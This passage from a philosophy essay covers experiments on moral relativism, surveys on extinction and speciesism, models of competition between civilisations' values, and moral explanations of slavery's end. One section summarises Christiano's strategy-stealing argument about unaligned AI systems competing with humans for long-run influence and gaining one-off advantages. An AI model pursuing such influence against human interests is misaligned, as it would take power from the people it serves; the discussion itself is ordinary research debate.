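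The version of Velvet that understands human pain without sharing it is the closest of these to Harman's invaders, who know exactly what they are doing and do not care. Most people thought that such an alien could simply be wrong. Feelings may still have made some difference among the minority who gave other answers. When Velvet had human feelings, 19 per cent of all participants chose "no truth of the matter" and 6 per cent chose "both correct". When Velvet only understood human pain, 7 per cent chose "no truth of the matter" and 23 per cent chose "both correct". Sousa and colleagues grouped the two answers together, but only "both correct" is clearly relativist.

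They also tested their own theory that people regard a harmful act as objectively wrong when they see it as unjust. In one experiment, 254 people read about Baako, a Mamilon who does something his people accept, and about another person who says the act is wrong whatever any culture's norms may be. When Baako suffocated a healthy child for being unattractive, 92 per cent agreed with that person, compared with 37 per cent when the child had a deadly, contagious disease and was unlikely to survive. When he stabbed an innocent young man to show off his power, 81 per cent agreed, compared with 43 per cent when he did it as a rite of passage.

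If these results carry over to the two civilisations, most people would say that an unprovoked attack on B was wrong even if A's code allowed it. But the experimenters had made the injustice obvious, whereas if the people of A sincerely believe that B deserved the attack, the two sides disagree about whether it was unjust. Sousa and colleagues acknowledge that they used only American participants and a few kinds of act. They also acknowledge that they changed several features of the original design at once, so they cannot say which change raised the number of objectivist answers.

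### What "one of them must be wrong" measures

These answers are problematic as evidence about objectivity because a relativist can also give the answer that psychologists call objectivist. Beebe (2021) points out in *The Empirical Case for Folk Indexical Moral Relativism* that if two Americans disagree about which side of the road to drive on in America, one of them must be wrong, even though convention determines the correct answer. Similarly, a cultural relativist will say that when two people from the same culture disagree about hitting children, only one can be right, because the answer depends on their shared moral code. Beebe includes some of his own earlier work in this criticism.

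Beebe thinks the experiments do measure something useful, namely when people regard two moral judgements as excluding each other. To explain the pattern, he proposes that ordinary speakers are *indexical relativists*, who use "wrong" somewhat as they use "I". If one person says "I am a doctor" and another says "I am not a doctor", both can be telling the truth because "I" refers to a different person each time. On Beebe's account, "wrong" likewise refers to the moral standards in force where the speaker uses it. Sam and a classmate contradict each other because they share those standards, but a Pentar and a classmate may not.

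Beebe argues that rival theories fit the answers less well. People would never say that one of two judges had to be mistaken if "stabbing is wrong" always meant "I disapprove of stabbing", and they should always say it if the sentence's meaning and truth never varied. On a subtler theory, the truth of a moral judgement depends on the standards of whoever is *assessing* it. The participants all come from cultures that forbid killing ugly children, so on that theory they should say that one judge is wrong even when the judge is a Pentar.

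Indexical relativism has to explain what A and B disagree about if each is describing its own code. Justin Khoo and Joshua Knobe asked participants about such disagreements in 2018. Beebe reports that when two judges came from different cultures rather than the same one, participants were just as likely to say that they disagreed, but less likely to say that one of them had to be wrong. Khoo and Knobe suggest that someone who makes a moral claim is proposing norms for the conversation, so two speakers can make incompatible proposals without either saying anything false.

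Sousa and colleagues' results weaken part of Beebe's case. If people excuse the Pentar because they think it has misunderstood the act, we can learn little from their answers about the meaning of "wrong". Beebe's other evidence includes studies in the United States, China, Poland and Ecuador. He and his collaborators found that people were more likely to say that one side must be mistaken when they held strong opinions or saw little disagreement in their own society. But someone who says that both sides could be correct about assisted suicide may only mean that she is unsure.

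Beebe thinks the best direct test of objectivism is in a 2018 study by Jennifer Cole Wright. Wright asked participants whether an act's rightness or wrongness depended on the individual's attitudes, on the community's, or on neither. About 78 per cent gave an objectivist answer for some moral issues and a different answer for others. It may therefore be a mistake to ask whether ordinary people are realists or relativists, as if each person had a single view.

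### Whose code counts?

In most of these experiments, the alien only comments on what a human has done. An invasion also raises the question of whether aliens may act on their own moral code. In *The moral universalism-relativism debate*, Quintelier, De Smet and Fessler (2013) designed experiments to separate agent relativism, which evaluates an act by the actor's moral code, from appraiser relativism, which evaluates it by the appraiser's.

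In their first experiment, 991 people, mostly from the United States and India, read about two ships. Everyone on Mr Williams's ship thinks whipping is an appropriate punishment, and nobody on Mr Johnson's ship does. Each officer whips a sailor for being drunk on watch. About 61 per cent said this was permissible for Williams, and 46 per cent said it was for Johnson. Most people gave both officers the same verdict, but about 17 per cent gave the agent-relativist answer that only Williams was permitted to whip the sailor.

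A second experiment, with 653 Americans, included a story about two alien species. Rococars value life and believe that murder is wrong. Pentars, borrowed from the earlier study, now value beauty, care nothing for life and believe that murder is permissible. A member of each species kills his own child for being ugly. Only 8 per cent of participants thought this permissible for the Rococar, compared with 26 per cent for the Pentar. About 71 per cent condemned both killings, so they held the Pentar to a standard that its own species rejects. (The Algerians in the earlier experiment may have made no difference because nobody had said that Algerians approve of stabbing.)

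Participants also judged whether other aliens spoke truly when they called these killings permissible. Of the people who condemned both killings, 58 per cent still accepted at least one such statement as true. They may be relativists, but it seems more likely that many of them took "true" to mean "true according to the speaker". That possibility affects every experiment that asks whether two moral beliefs can both be correct.

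Agent relativism also seems to be more common in judgements about family duties than in judgements about killing, where it is fairly rare. Asked whether people do their duty by putting their ageing parents in a good old-age home, 62 per cent of respondents let the answer depend on the customs of the person's country.

### Judging the end of humanity

Other surveys cover outcomes instead of acts. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) surveyed 183 Americans for *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, and 78 per cent called human extinction bad. For *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked two American samples and one Chinese sample about extinction within the next hundred years. In each sample, between 66 and 70 per cent called it bad, between 6 and 10 per cent called it good, and the rest, roughly a quarter, thought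 it neither.

Schubert and colleagues adapted a thought experiment of Parfit's to find out whether people see extinction as more than a very large number of deaths. They asked participants to rank no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. Participants who ranked these in that order, from best to worst, then said which difference was greater, that between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying, or that between 80 and 100 per cent dying. The first difference involves four times as many deaths as the second, but only the second includes the end of humanity. If each death counts equally, anyone who thinks the second difference is greater must regard the end of humanity as worse than the deaths of a further 60 per cent of the population.

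The researchers then varied the scenario. In one version the victims were zebras. In another the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, and in a fourth survivors would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness. The table gives the percentage of participants who thought the second difference was greater.

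| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People who put extinction risk first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | – | – |
| Sterility | 47 | 29 | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50 | 39 | – | – |
| Utopian future | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

The last column covers only 65 people, all of whom had named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The percentages leave out anyone who gave an unexpected ranking, including about a third of the Oxford students who saw the basic version.

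Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and tend to overlook the future unless someone mentions it. The sterility version is the closest to the philosophers' case in which nobody dies early, and it made a clear difference in the British sample but not in the American one. The utopian version had the largest effect, as we would expect if people cared about future welfare. But participants given that version were also told that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture forever, so those who cared mainly about achievements had reason to give the same answer.

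Many participants thought that losing the last fifth of the zebras was worse than losing the first four fifths. Neither loyalty to their own kind nor hope for descendants explains this, because zebras are another species. The participants may think that a species is worth preserving for its own sake, as Frick thinks humanity is. They could think this and still care far more about humans, because the question compares two losses of zebras, not a loss of zebras with a loss of people.

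In Coleman and colleagues' study, the reasons participants endorsed most strongly for thinking extinction bad were the loss of all human progress, the failure of our duty to future generations and the pain of the people who would die. An impartial observer could accept all three. But the participants were human, and their answers do not show whether they think aliens ought to agree that extinction is bad. None of the scenarios in Schubert and colleagues' study mentions a successor, so the answers do not show whether people would mind extinction less if another civilisation replaced humanity.

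### May other species put themselves first?

Williams thought that his visitors could be loyal to their own species just as humans are to theirs. Psychologists have asked the public about something similar. *Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) reports six studies with 2,217 participants, in which most people gave priority to humans over animals even when the animals had equal or more advanced mental capacities. In two of the studies, many participants judged that *all* individuals, not only humans, should put members of their own species first.

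*Humans first* calls this view "species-relativism", but it is a belief about agent-relative reasons, not moral relativism. Some participants also tended to think that humans have superior value in an absolute sense, which would give alien visitors a reason to put humans first too. Williams rejected that idea, so ordinary loyalty to humanity may be a little less modest than he described.

Adults have a very strong preference for humans over animals, though this may be a poor guide to how people would treat a rival civilisation. *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (Wilks, Caviola and colleagues, 2021) found that almost all adults would save one human rather than 100 dogs or pigs. Among children aged five to nine, many valued a dog's life as much as a human's, and most would save ten pigs over one person. *Becoming speciesist* (Caviola and Wilks, 2025) likewise found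 that, in the United States and Spain, children were less likely than adults to put humans before monkeys.

These findings complicate the claim that our partiality evolved. If preference for one's own species grows stronger between childhood and adulthood, upbringing may be responsible for much of it, although many inherited tendencies also appear late. An origin in upbringing would not justify the preference, since people can learn prejudices from their parents, but debunking it would require a different explanation from the one about small ancestral groups.

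### Why a majority cannot decide the matter

Professional philosophers disagree too. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, run by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 62 per cent of respondents accepted or leaned towards moral realism and about 26 per cent towards anti-realism. Anti-realists include people who think that all moral claims are false and people who think that moral claims express attitudes, so the 26 per cent are not all relativists. Moral realists, for their part, need not accept agent-neutral value. A majority of experts is good evidence in fields where we can check the experts' record independently, as we can with weather forecasters, but we have no independent record of moral truths to check philosophers against.

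Surveys can test philosophers' claims about ordinary thought. Harman held that saying the invaders ought not to harm us misuses language, yet most of Quintelier and colleagues' participants were willing to call a killing by an alien impermissible by standards the alien did not share. Quintelier and colleagues also use their results against philosophers who argue that morality is universal by definition because everyone uses moral words that way, since the participants did not all use those words in the same way.

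Evidence of what people mean by "wrong" does not show that anything is wrong. The philosopher J. L. Mackie believed that people ordinarily intend their moral judgements as objective truths, and he concluded that they are in error. A realist can likewise reply to a survey full of relativists that they are mistaken. For a relativist, a survey of A could show whether A's code permits conquest, but not whether there is any further truth by which to judge that code.

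Likewise, people's preference for their own species does not show that they are right to have it. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* distinguishes Peter Singer's claim that species membership does not justify treating humans differently from the testable claim that species membership drives people's judgements. Singer could accept every finding in *Humans first* and conclude that the prejudice is even more widespread than he had thought.

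## Models of competition between values

Suppose the people of A come to believe that conquest is wrong, while the people of B do not. A may then have the better morality and the worse chance of surviving. Writers on the far future often claim that moral norms give little guidance on which systems will come to dominate. They could mean any of three things:

- Knowing which morality is true would not help anyone predict which civilisation will prevail.
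- The norms a civilisation accepts make no difference to whether it prevails.
- Morality gives no answer to the question of which civilisation *ought* to prevail.

These claims are easy to confuse, but an argument for one may not support the others. If A loses because its people refuse to attack, accepted norms have made a great difference, even if nobody could have predicted the result from the truth about conquest. And a neutral evaluator who adds up welfare can say which victory would be better (14 is more than 12) without knowing who will win. Most models of competition support the claim about prediction. They also assume that accepted norms matter, since these models describe how a group's values affect its growth.

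### Huxley's cosmic process

The biologist T. H. Huxley gave an early version of the claim about prediction in an Oxford lecture in 1893. He called the struggle for existence the "cosmic process" and contrasted it with the "ethical process", in which law and custom restrain people from trampling on their neighbours. He thought the conduct we call good is the opposite, in every respect, of the conduct that brings success in the struggle.

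Huxley also warned that "fittest" sounds like "best" but means something different. In the prolegomena to *Evolution and Ethics* (1894), he wrote that the survivors are the forms best adapted to the conditions of their time. If the northern hemisphere grew cold again, the fittest might be lichens and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red.

He still thought norms had some power. People had already changed the course of social life through law, and he hoped that a species that had turned the wolf into a sheepdog could do something to curb its own savage instincts. But he expected those instincts to remain a powerful obstacle for as long as the world lasts. Leslie Stephen, in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence* (1893), replied that this was not a cheerful prospect, and feared that humanity "may get the worst of it".

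The Spectator objected in May 1893 that Huxley's goal, the survival of the ethically best, would require us to assess people's worth before helping them, whereas Christian compassion goes to those who need it most. It also questioned his description of ethics as a check on the cosmic process. That doubt is reasonable, because Huxley accepted that moral feelings had evolved, and if kindness helped some groups outlast others, it was always part of that process.

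### Generosity at home, hostility abroad

In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007), Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles used a computer to simulate people who were either altruistic or selfish towards their own group, and either tolerant or hostile towards outsiders. Altruists accepted a loss to benefit their group. Hostile people gave up the gains that tolerant people made from peaceful dealings with other groups. Those who were both altruistic and hostile risked their lives fighting for their group, and groups with more of these fighters tended to win wars and take over the losers' territory.

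In simulations of conditions meant to resemble those of early humans, neither altruism nor hostility could spread by itself, but the two could spread together. The populations tended to settle into one of two states, one with many hostile altruists and frequent wars, and the other with many tolerant but selfish people and little war.

A simulation of this kind shows that the two traits could have evolved together, but not that they did, and its results depend on assumptions about how often early groups fought. Still, it gives us reason not to expect good traits to all win together, or bad traits to do so. People who would die for their neighbours may prevail because they are also willing to kill strangers. Huxley's ethical process could then flourish within both A and B while making war between them more likely.

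### Seven conditions for following the moral truth

Some people hope that any sufficiently advanced civilisation will eventually discover what is right and do it. Jim Buhler (2023), in *What the Moral Truth might be makes no difference to what will happen*, replies that a civilisation would have to meet seven conditions:

1. There is a moral truth.
2. It is possible to find this truth and recognise it.
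3. The civilisation finds something that it takes to be the moral truth.
4. It accepts what it has found, however counterintuitive.
5. What it has found really is the moral truth.
6. It succeeds in acting on it.
7. It never stops doing so.

Buhler gives no probabilities. If each condition had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all seven holding would be about 21 per cent, and at 50 per cent each it would be less than 1 per cent. But dividing an outcome into enough steps can make it look unlikely, and a civilisation wise enough to recognise the moral truth might well manage the remaining steps. The argument therefore depends on Buhler's reasons for doubting particular steps.

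Buhler is sympathetic to the view that pleasure and suffering are objectively good and bad, but sees no reason to assume that anyone could discover a more complicated truth. A civilisation that did discover such a truth might also dislike it. He quotes the writer Brian Tomasik, who says that if someone published the moral truth in a book, he would read it out of interest but would not feel obliged to obey it.

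Buhler's remaining reason is competition. Suppose the moral truth is to maximise something good and minimise something bad. Denmark follows it, while France just wants as much of space as it can get. Denmark has to spend some resources on making sure its colonies do more good than harm. France can spend everything on ships and weapons, so it expands faster. Unless the moral truth happens to be one of the goals that best promote expansion, civilisations that follow it will end up with a small share of the universe.

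One commenter on Buhler's essay argued that he had concluded far too much from the seven conditions, because humans fail the last four and yet moral facts sometimes influence their actions in ways that matter. Buhler agreed, adding that we should expect people's actions to be further from the moral truth the more complex it is. This is a large concession, because even if A follows the moral truth only half the time, that truth makes a great difference if that half includes the decision not to exterminate B.

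The computer scientist Wei Dai suggested that a civilisation may need to be good at philosophy, and motivated by its results, to become truly powerful. Philosophy helped to produce logic and science, which helped the West to dominate the Earth. If the same skill also reveals moral truths, competition might favour civilisations that follow them. Buhler said that he had not seriously considered this and that it changed his mind somewhat, but he thought it would require the *orthogonality thesis* (that a mind of any level of intelligence can have almost any goal) to be almost completely false. Another commenter pointed out that Western domination had involved genocide and colonisation, and that science had contributed to it by making the West stronger without making it kinder.

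Buhler first called his essay "It Doesn't Matter what the Moral Truth might be". He changed the title a day later because it seemed to be a claim about what matters, when he only wanted to predict what would happen.

### Values that expand

In a sequel, *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, Buhler argues that some values lead to more expansion than others, so we should expect the civilisations that control the most territory to hold the values that lead to more expansion. He draws on the economist Robin Hanson, who argued in 1998 that colonists at the leading edge of an expanding civilisation would come to value whatever kept them there.

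The selection can happen within a civilisation or between civilisations. Buhler expects it to be much stronger within one, where there are many more competitors, unless the civilisation fixes its values early. He calls the thesis trivially true but is unsure how strong the effect is. Carl Shulman has argued that people who want to fill the universe with rich, happy lives could colonise it first and create those lives later, so they would expand almost as fast as beings who cared only about expansion.

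One of Buhler's readers thought the effect between civilisations would be extremely weak. Another observed that if even moderately ambitious civilisations can travel at close to the speed of light, the most ambitious can hardly go faster. Hanson's argument also applies mainly to the frontier. Most people in an old civilisation would live far behind it, where competition might reward durability and the efficient use of materials.

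Which civilisations reach the most advanced technology possible may depend largely on how many routes lead to it. One reader compared this technology to the top of a mountain. If there are many paths to the top, a civilisation with scruples can avoid the ones it objects to. But if the only path involves creating minds that suffer, only civilisations willing to create them will reach the top, whether or not they have scruples about it.

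### How much a small advantage matters

A simple model shows what is at stake in these disputes. Suppose that one value system controls 1 per cent of all resources, other value systems control the rest, and the small one's resources grow faster by a constant rate *d* per year. After *t* years, the ratio of its resources to everyone else's is

*e*^(*dt*) / 99.

It reaches parity when this ratio equals 1, which takes ln(99)/*d* years.

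| Advantage per year (*d*) | Years until it controls half | Years until it controls nine tenths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 460 | about 680 |
| 0.001 | about 4,600 | about 6,800 |
| 0 | never | never |

Even an advantage of a tenth of a percentage point is decisive within a few thousand years, a short time on the scale of the universe. A value system that began with just one millionth of all resources, a ten-thousandth of the share in the table, would need only three times as long to reach parity.

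Ordinary differences in thrift could produce such an advantage. If resources yield 5 per cent a year, a group that reinvests everything grows by 5 per cent a year, while a group that spends a fifth of its returns on improving its members' lives grows by 4 per cent. In this case, *d* is 0.01 in favour of the thrifty group.

The model's assumptions that resources can keep growing exponentially and that the advantage never fades may not hold in space. If two civilisations set out at the same time in different directions, and one travels 1 per cent faster, the volume it has reached will stay about 3 per cent larger than the other's as long as they never meet. An advantage in speed therefore need not give the faster civilisation almost everything, whereas an advantage in growth rate does in the model.

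### Stealing the winner's strategy

If *d* is zero, shares never change. The main argument for expecting this is named after the strategy-stealing argument in game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark never hurts the player who makes it, so the second player cannot have a strategy that guarantees a win. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then "steal" it.

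Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, applied the idea to competition between humans and unaligned AI systems, whose goals differ from ours. He assumed that for any strategy such a system could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much influence. If the AI system gets ahead by building factories that build more factories, the humans can do the same. Both can wait until the competition is over to use what they have gained, so the humans' values affect what they do with their factories but not how many they have.

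The assumption protects a group's share but does not increase it, so if A starts with 1 per cent, it ends with 1 per cent. It also does not rule out one-off advantages. Christiano allowed that an AI system might gain such an advantage by caring more about the distant future than people do. Wei Dai objected that this alone could make us lose much of the future's potential value. If A and B start with equal resources and a single event quadruples B's, B will have four fifths of the total and will keep that share even if *d* is zero from then on.

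Christiano presented strategy-stealing as a premise for use in other arguments, not as an established fact. Wei Dai doubted that it should be the default assumption, partly because people cannot copy a strategy that is too subtle for them to understand. Christiano himself worried that people would hand over their resources to an unaligned system because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

### Where copying fails

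The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that good values may have competitive disadvantages that agents cannot remove by copying their rivals' strategies. In *Consciousness and Competition*, an interview with ForeCast, he describes "locusts", agents that value growth for its own sake. Suppose that a civilisation could reach the next galaxy 1 per cent faster by wastefully burning up the whole of the one it was in. Locusts would do it. A civilisation that wanted to fill the galaxy with good lives could copy the locusts and keep its share of the universe, but that share would then be worth very little. If it refused to copy them, it would fall behind.

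The same difficulty affects Shulman's plan of colonising first and living well later. In the example of thrift, the group that would spend a fifth of its returns on better lives can keep up by reinvesting everything for now. But it can live better later only if the race ends and leaves something to spend.

Constraints also put a civilisation at a disadvantage. If A will not lie, steal or exploit its workers, it cannot copy a rival whose success depends on those things. A civilisation that values frail biological people has to defend them, while a rival with nobody to protect can use the same resources to attack. Finally, values may drift as one generation designs or educates the next. A civilisation that wants its successors to share its values must spend time checking that they do and hesitate before founding distant colonies, whereas one that does not care what its successors value can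 multiply freely.

We can easily find a rival with an advantage if we can choose from every possible set of values, but few actual groups want to burn galaxies. How much these examples matter therefore depends on how often such values would arise and how large a competitive advantage they would give. Carlsmith also regrets the word "locust" because it makes the rivals sound like pests. To succeed, these rivals would have to build excellent spaceships and understand the universe very well. We don't know whether they would be conscious or have anything else of value in their lives, but if they did, their victory could be much less bleak.

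Carlsmith also considers the hope that the victors will be intelligent enough to discover the moral truth. Even if they discover it and it motivates them to some extent, weakening that motivation may give them an advantage. He compares this to mathematics, where being correct usually makes a civilisation more powerful. If being wrong in one area of mathematics helped, enough competition would produce excellent mathematicians with a blind spot there. In the same way, competition could produce beings who know that conquest is wrong and easily ignore it. This argument is a better reason than the seven conditions to doubt that moral truth predicts the winner, because it applies even if there is a moral truth and the competitors know it.

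One possible remedy is to stop such values from arising, or from gaining enough power to start a race. Carlsmith finds the necessary restrictions disturbing. A government strong enough to prevent every dangerous form of competition could also end experimentation and moral progress, and make its own mistakes permanent.

### Races that nobody wants

Competition can also make every party worse off by its own standards, as in an arms race or a war between two civilisations that each give their own welfare five times the weight of the other's. Carlsmith regards this as an easier problem in principle, because nobody wants the waste. The parties need a way to make promises that each can trust.

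Promises don't help if one side values the conflict itself. Suppose that B adds 40 points to any outcome in which it fights, because it enjoys war for its own sake. Mutual war is then worth 58 to B instead of 18, while peace is still worth 48, so B prefers war even if it fully trusts A's promise of peace.

In a Hear This Idea interview, *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, the researcher Guive Assadi discusses what happens when nobody manages to coordinate. He defines an *evolutionary future* as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The spread of farming may be an example. Farmers got more calories from each piece of land than foragers did, so their numbers grew faster and they could drive the foragers out, even though farming may have brought more disease and a worse life. Assadi admits that the people who took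 up farming left no written accounts of why they did so.

Assadi also discusses Hanson's idea that we live in a "dreamtime". Economies are growing faster than populations, so people can keep customs and beliefs that do nothing for their survival. Hanson expects this to end when technology approaches its limits and population catches up. If he is right, today's weak link between a society's values and its survival may be temporary. Assadi considers whether world government, strong international agreements or technologies that favour defence could let humanity choose its future instead.

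### Convergence and trade

A treaty lets groups with different values avoid the worst outcomes. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, asks whether people could also reach a future that is nearly as good as possible. This could happen if most of those in power discovered what is good and wanted to bring it about, as Parfit hoped people would under ideal conditions. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is unlikely whether or not moral realism is true.

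If moral realism is true, the correct morality may strike most people as alien. They might believe it and remain unmoved, or avoid learning about it in case it did move them. If moral realism is false, there is little reason to expect people who start with different values to end up with the same ones. Even two people who want only to maximise happiness would still have to agree on which of countless possible experiences are the happiest.

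Moorhouse and MacAskill are not reassured by how much people agree today. Almost everyone values health and wealth, but partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. They compare moral reflection to a walk in which two people set out from the same place in different directions and are still close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles.

Greater wealth might help, because people tire of spending on themselves sooner than they run out of good causes. But the evidence so far is weak. The world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn about $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that.

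Patience might also help altruists compete. People who care about future generations have more reason to save, so in the model of growth they could be the thrifty group that goes from 1 per cent to half in about 460 years. But Forethought notes that a patient egoist or fanatic would gain just as much, and the important decisions may come too soon for saving to matter.

Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about trade between groups. Suppose most people want a pleasant, recognisably human civilisation, while a few want as much happiness as the universe can hold. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. People with good values might therefore achieve a great deal with a small share of power, just as a rich collector can buy most of the surviving coins of Julius Caesar without owning most of the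 world's wealth.

Arguments like these led MacAskill to raise his estimate of how good the future will be, if humanity survives, from less than 1 per cent of what it could be to between 5 and 10 per cent. The new estimate is a judgement rather than a calculation. In a summary, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, he writes that a near-best future is very unlikely by default and that people will have to try hard to bring it about.

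Trade, like Parfit's argument for restraint, does little for the defenceless. If B can conquer A at no risk, B will trade only if A can offer more than conquest would bring, or if B has scruples about conquest. Accepted norms therefore matter a great deal, because under a rule against conquest B must bargain for what it could otherwise take.

### Winning and being right

Even if a perfect model showed that B's values would prevail, the people of A could not conclude from it that those values were good. They would also have to assume that whatever prevails is right. Under that assumption, nobody could know whether the attack on A was wrong until the war was over, and the answer would change if a third civilisation later defeated B.

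A forecast can still matter to a neutral evaluator, because it affects estimates of how much is lost when a civilisation dies out. If competition is strong enough to turn *every* surviving civilisation into locusts that create nothing of value, the lost civilisation would not have had a good future either, and its extinction would be a smaller loss than its people suppose. This reasoning relies on the forecast for its facts, but also on a separate judgement that a universe of locusts is worth little.

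People sometimes defend competition on the grounds that it produced us. Carlsmith replies by imagining a process that creates larger and larger fish, which eat the smaller ones. A middle-sized fish can be glad that the process created it and still have good reason to stop the process before it creates larger fish.

The victors' approval is no better as evidence that the outcome was good. Assadi expects that whoever lives in the future will probably think their world is reasonable, since most systems work better when the people in them prefer them. If B conquers A, B's descendants may study the war carefully and sincerely conclude that B's victory was for the best, but A's descendants would probably have concluded the same about A's victory if A had won.

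## The historical record: norms and survival

Models can show how a norm might help or harm the civilisation that follows it, but we need historical evidence to learn whether this has happened. A norm can affect survival because people *believe* it, as when the people of A don't attack because they think conquest is wrong. Some philosophers think its *truth* can matter too, so that an unjust society is weaker because it really is unjust.

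A *moral explanation* cites a moral fact as a cause. The paper *Moral Explanations* gives the example "The injustice of slavery contributed to its demise". If such explanations are good, realists gain some evidence for their view, since anything that helps bring down an institution is presumably real. We would also have a reason to expect just societies to outlast unjust ones.

### Harman's challenge and Sturgeon's test

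Harman's *Ethics and observation* (1977) gives a reason to doubt that moral facts explain anything. Someone turns a corner, sees children set fire to a cat, and immediately thinks that this is wrong. To explain her thought, we need to mention the children, the burning cat and her moral upbringing, but we don't seem to need to assume that burning the cat really is wrong. Harman contrasts her with a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." The best explanation of the physicist's thought includes a real proton that made the trail.

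The same doubt applies to history. Abolitionists campaigned against slavery because they believed it was wrong, and they would have done so whether or not that belief was true. False beliefs can be just as powerful. The belief in witches led European courts to execute tens of thousands of people for witchcraft, though witches did not exist.

Harman does not conclude from this alone that there are no moral facts. Claims about the average American never explain what we observe about a particular American, yet we can have evidence for them. Moral facts might similarly sum up facts of other kinds.

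Nicholas Sturgeon, the critic who had persuaded Nagel to give up his early argument, replied that moral facts pass the same tests as other facts. According to the test he proposed, which Peped's *Summary* quotes, if an assumption is irrelevant to explaining an event, the event would have happened even if the assumption had been false. Notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) list three of his examples. A morally decent Hitler would not have ordered the Holocaust. If the children had not been treating the cat wrongly, we would not have thought that they were. If slavery in the United States had been less bad, the movement against it would have grown more slowly.

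Harman's supporters can object that these examples change more than the moral facts. Children who were not treating the cat wrongly would have been doing something else, such as stroking it. If they still burned the cat but burning cats were not wrong, the passer-by would still think it was. Sturgeon answers that the same is true in science, according to course notes from Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021). If the theory of protons were false but the trail looked the same, a physicist trained in that theory would still think a proton had gone by.

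Sturgeon's reply works as a defence, because it shows that Harman's test is unfair if we may rely on our physics but not on our moral theory when we apply it. But people with other moral theories can use the same test. A slaveholder who thought abolition was unjust could say, just as confidently, that the South would not have seceded if abolition had been less unjust. To choose between these explanations, we need to know how an injustice could cause its effects.

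### Railton's mechanism

Peter Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, describes one way this could happen. He starts with a roof that collapses under snow. A builder may explain that, in a place with so much snow, the rafters ought to have been eight inches deep instead of six. This "ought" is not mysterious, because roofs have to carry snow and weak ones fall down. Railton thinks a moral "ought" can explain events in a similar way.

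He proposes an agent-neutral standard, on which an arrangement is right if people would rationally approve of it when they were fully informed and counted the interests of everyone affected equally. A society that falls short of this standard may then change in four steps:

1. The society gives too little weight to the interests of some group.
2. Members of the group become discontented. They may lose morale or stop respecting authority.
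3. If circumstances allow them to organise, they and their allies press for change.
4. The society's norms come to give their interests more weight.

The second step is a reply to Harman, because the discontent does not depend on anyone's moral beliefs. Some members may stop cooperating even while everyone thinks the society is just. The belief that it is unjust may come later, partly as a result.

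If Railton is right, norms should come closest to his standard where almost everyone can harm others and almost everyone gains from restraint. His clearest examples are the prohibitions on aggression, theft and promise-breaking, which he contrasts with questions of slavery, caste and the position of women, where a few people hold most of the power. He also thinks moral concern has tended to widen from the family band to the tribe, the nation and finally the species. He admits that expanding societies often subjugated the people they took in, and he calls his historical accounts "sketchy, one-sided, simple-minded".

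Railton also does not think progress is guaranteed. A group may be too scattered to organise, or its rulers may be too strong. Its members may have learned not to want what they lack. Children and future generations cannot press for anything, so they depend on people who care about them. Railton's own counterexample is plantation slavery in the Americas, which emerged late in world history and lasted for hundreds of years.

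He extends the mechanism to relations between societies, which can threaten each other, resist control and refuse to cooperate. But a society has to survive to do any of these things. Suppose A has conquered B. If A kills B's people and takes their land, it gets 12 units, as before. If it enslaves them, their labour raises this to 15, minus whatever A loses to their resistance. Slavery is A's best option as long as that loss is less than 3. Above that, A does better by killing them. Peace is worth only 8, so A never does best by going back to it, however fiercely B's people resist.

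Resistance therefore leads towards justice only if extermination would also harm the oppressor, or if the oppressor has scruples about it. Slaves have some power over an owner who needs their labour, but a people has much less power over an invader who only wants its land. According to a comment in an early draft of *Should we expect moral convergence?*, Railton's mechanism might also stop working in the far future, when most agents may no longer have roughly equal physical and intellectual capabilities.

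### Cohen on the end of slavery

Cohen (1997), in *The arc of the moral universe*, applies this kind of explanation to slavery. Michael Blake (2012), in a review of *The Arc of the Moral Universe and Other Essays*, summarises the argument, which has five steps:

1. Slaves had basic interests in material well-being, autonomy and dignity.
2. Slavery was unjust because it conflicted with those interests.
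3. The same conflict led slaves to resist, and led other people to oppose slavery on moral grounds.
4. Resistance and opposition made slavery more expensive and harder to maintain.
5. So the injustice of slavery is part of the explanation of why it ended.

Good evidence supports the third and fourth steps. Slaves ran away, worked slowly and broke tools, and owners had to pay for overseers and patrols. In the French colony of Saint-Domingue, a revolt that began in 1791 ended slavery and led to the founding of Haiti. During the American Civil War, about 180,000 Black men served in the Union army, many of whom had escaped from slavery.

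Moral arguments sometimes influenced slaveholders too. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) describes William Henry Brisbane, a Baptist minister who owned slaves in South Carolina and edited a proslavery paper. In 1835 he read a textbook that condemned slavery as a violation of the right to personal liberty. The argument shook him because he could not refute it without rejecting his own republican principles. He went on defending slavery for a while, but later freed his slaves and became an abolitionist.

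The main difficulty for Cohen is how long slavery lasted. According to IBW21's *American Slavery and the Relentless Unforeseen*, European governments and settlers hardly challenged it for two centuries after the Portuguese set up the first plantations with enslaved Africans. Slave revolts did not noticeably slow its growth. If slavery was unjust all along, its injustice cannot by itself explain why serious opposition began in the mid-eighteenth century.

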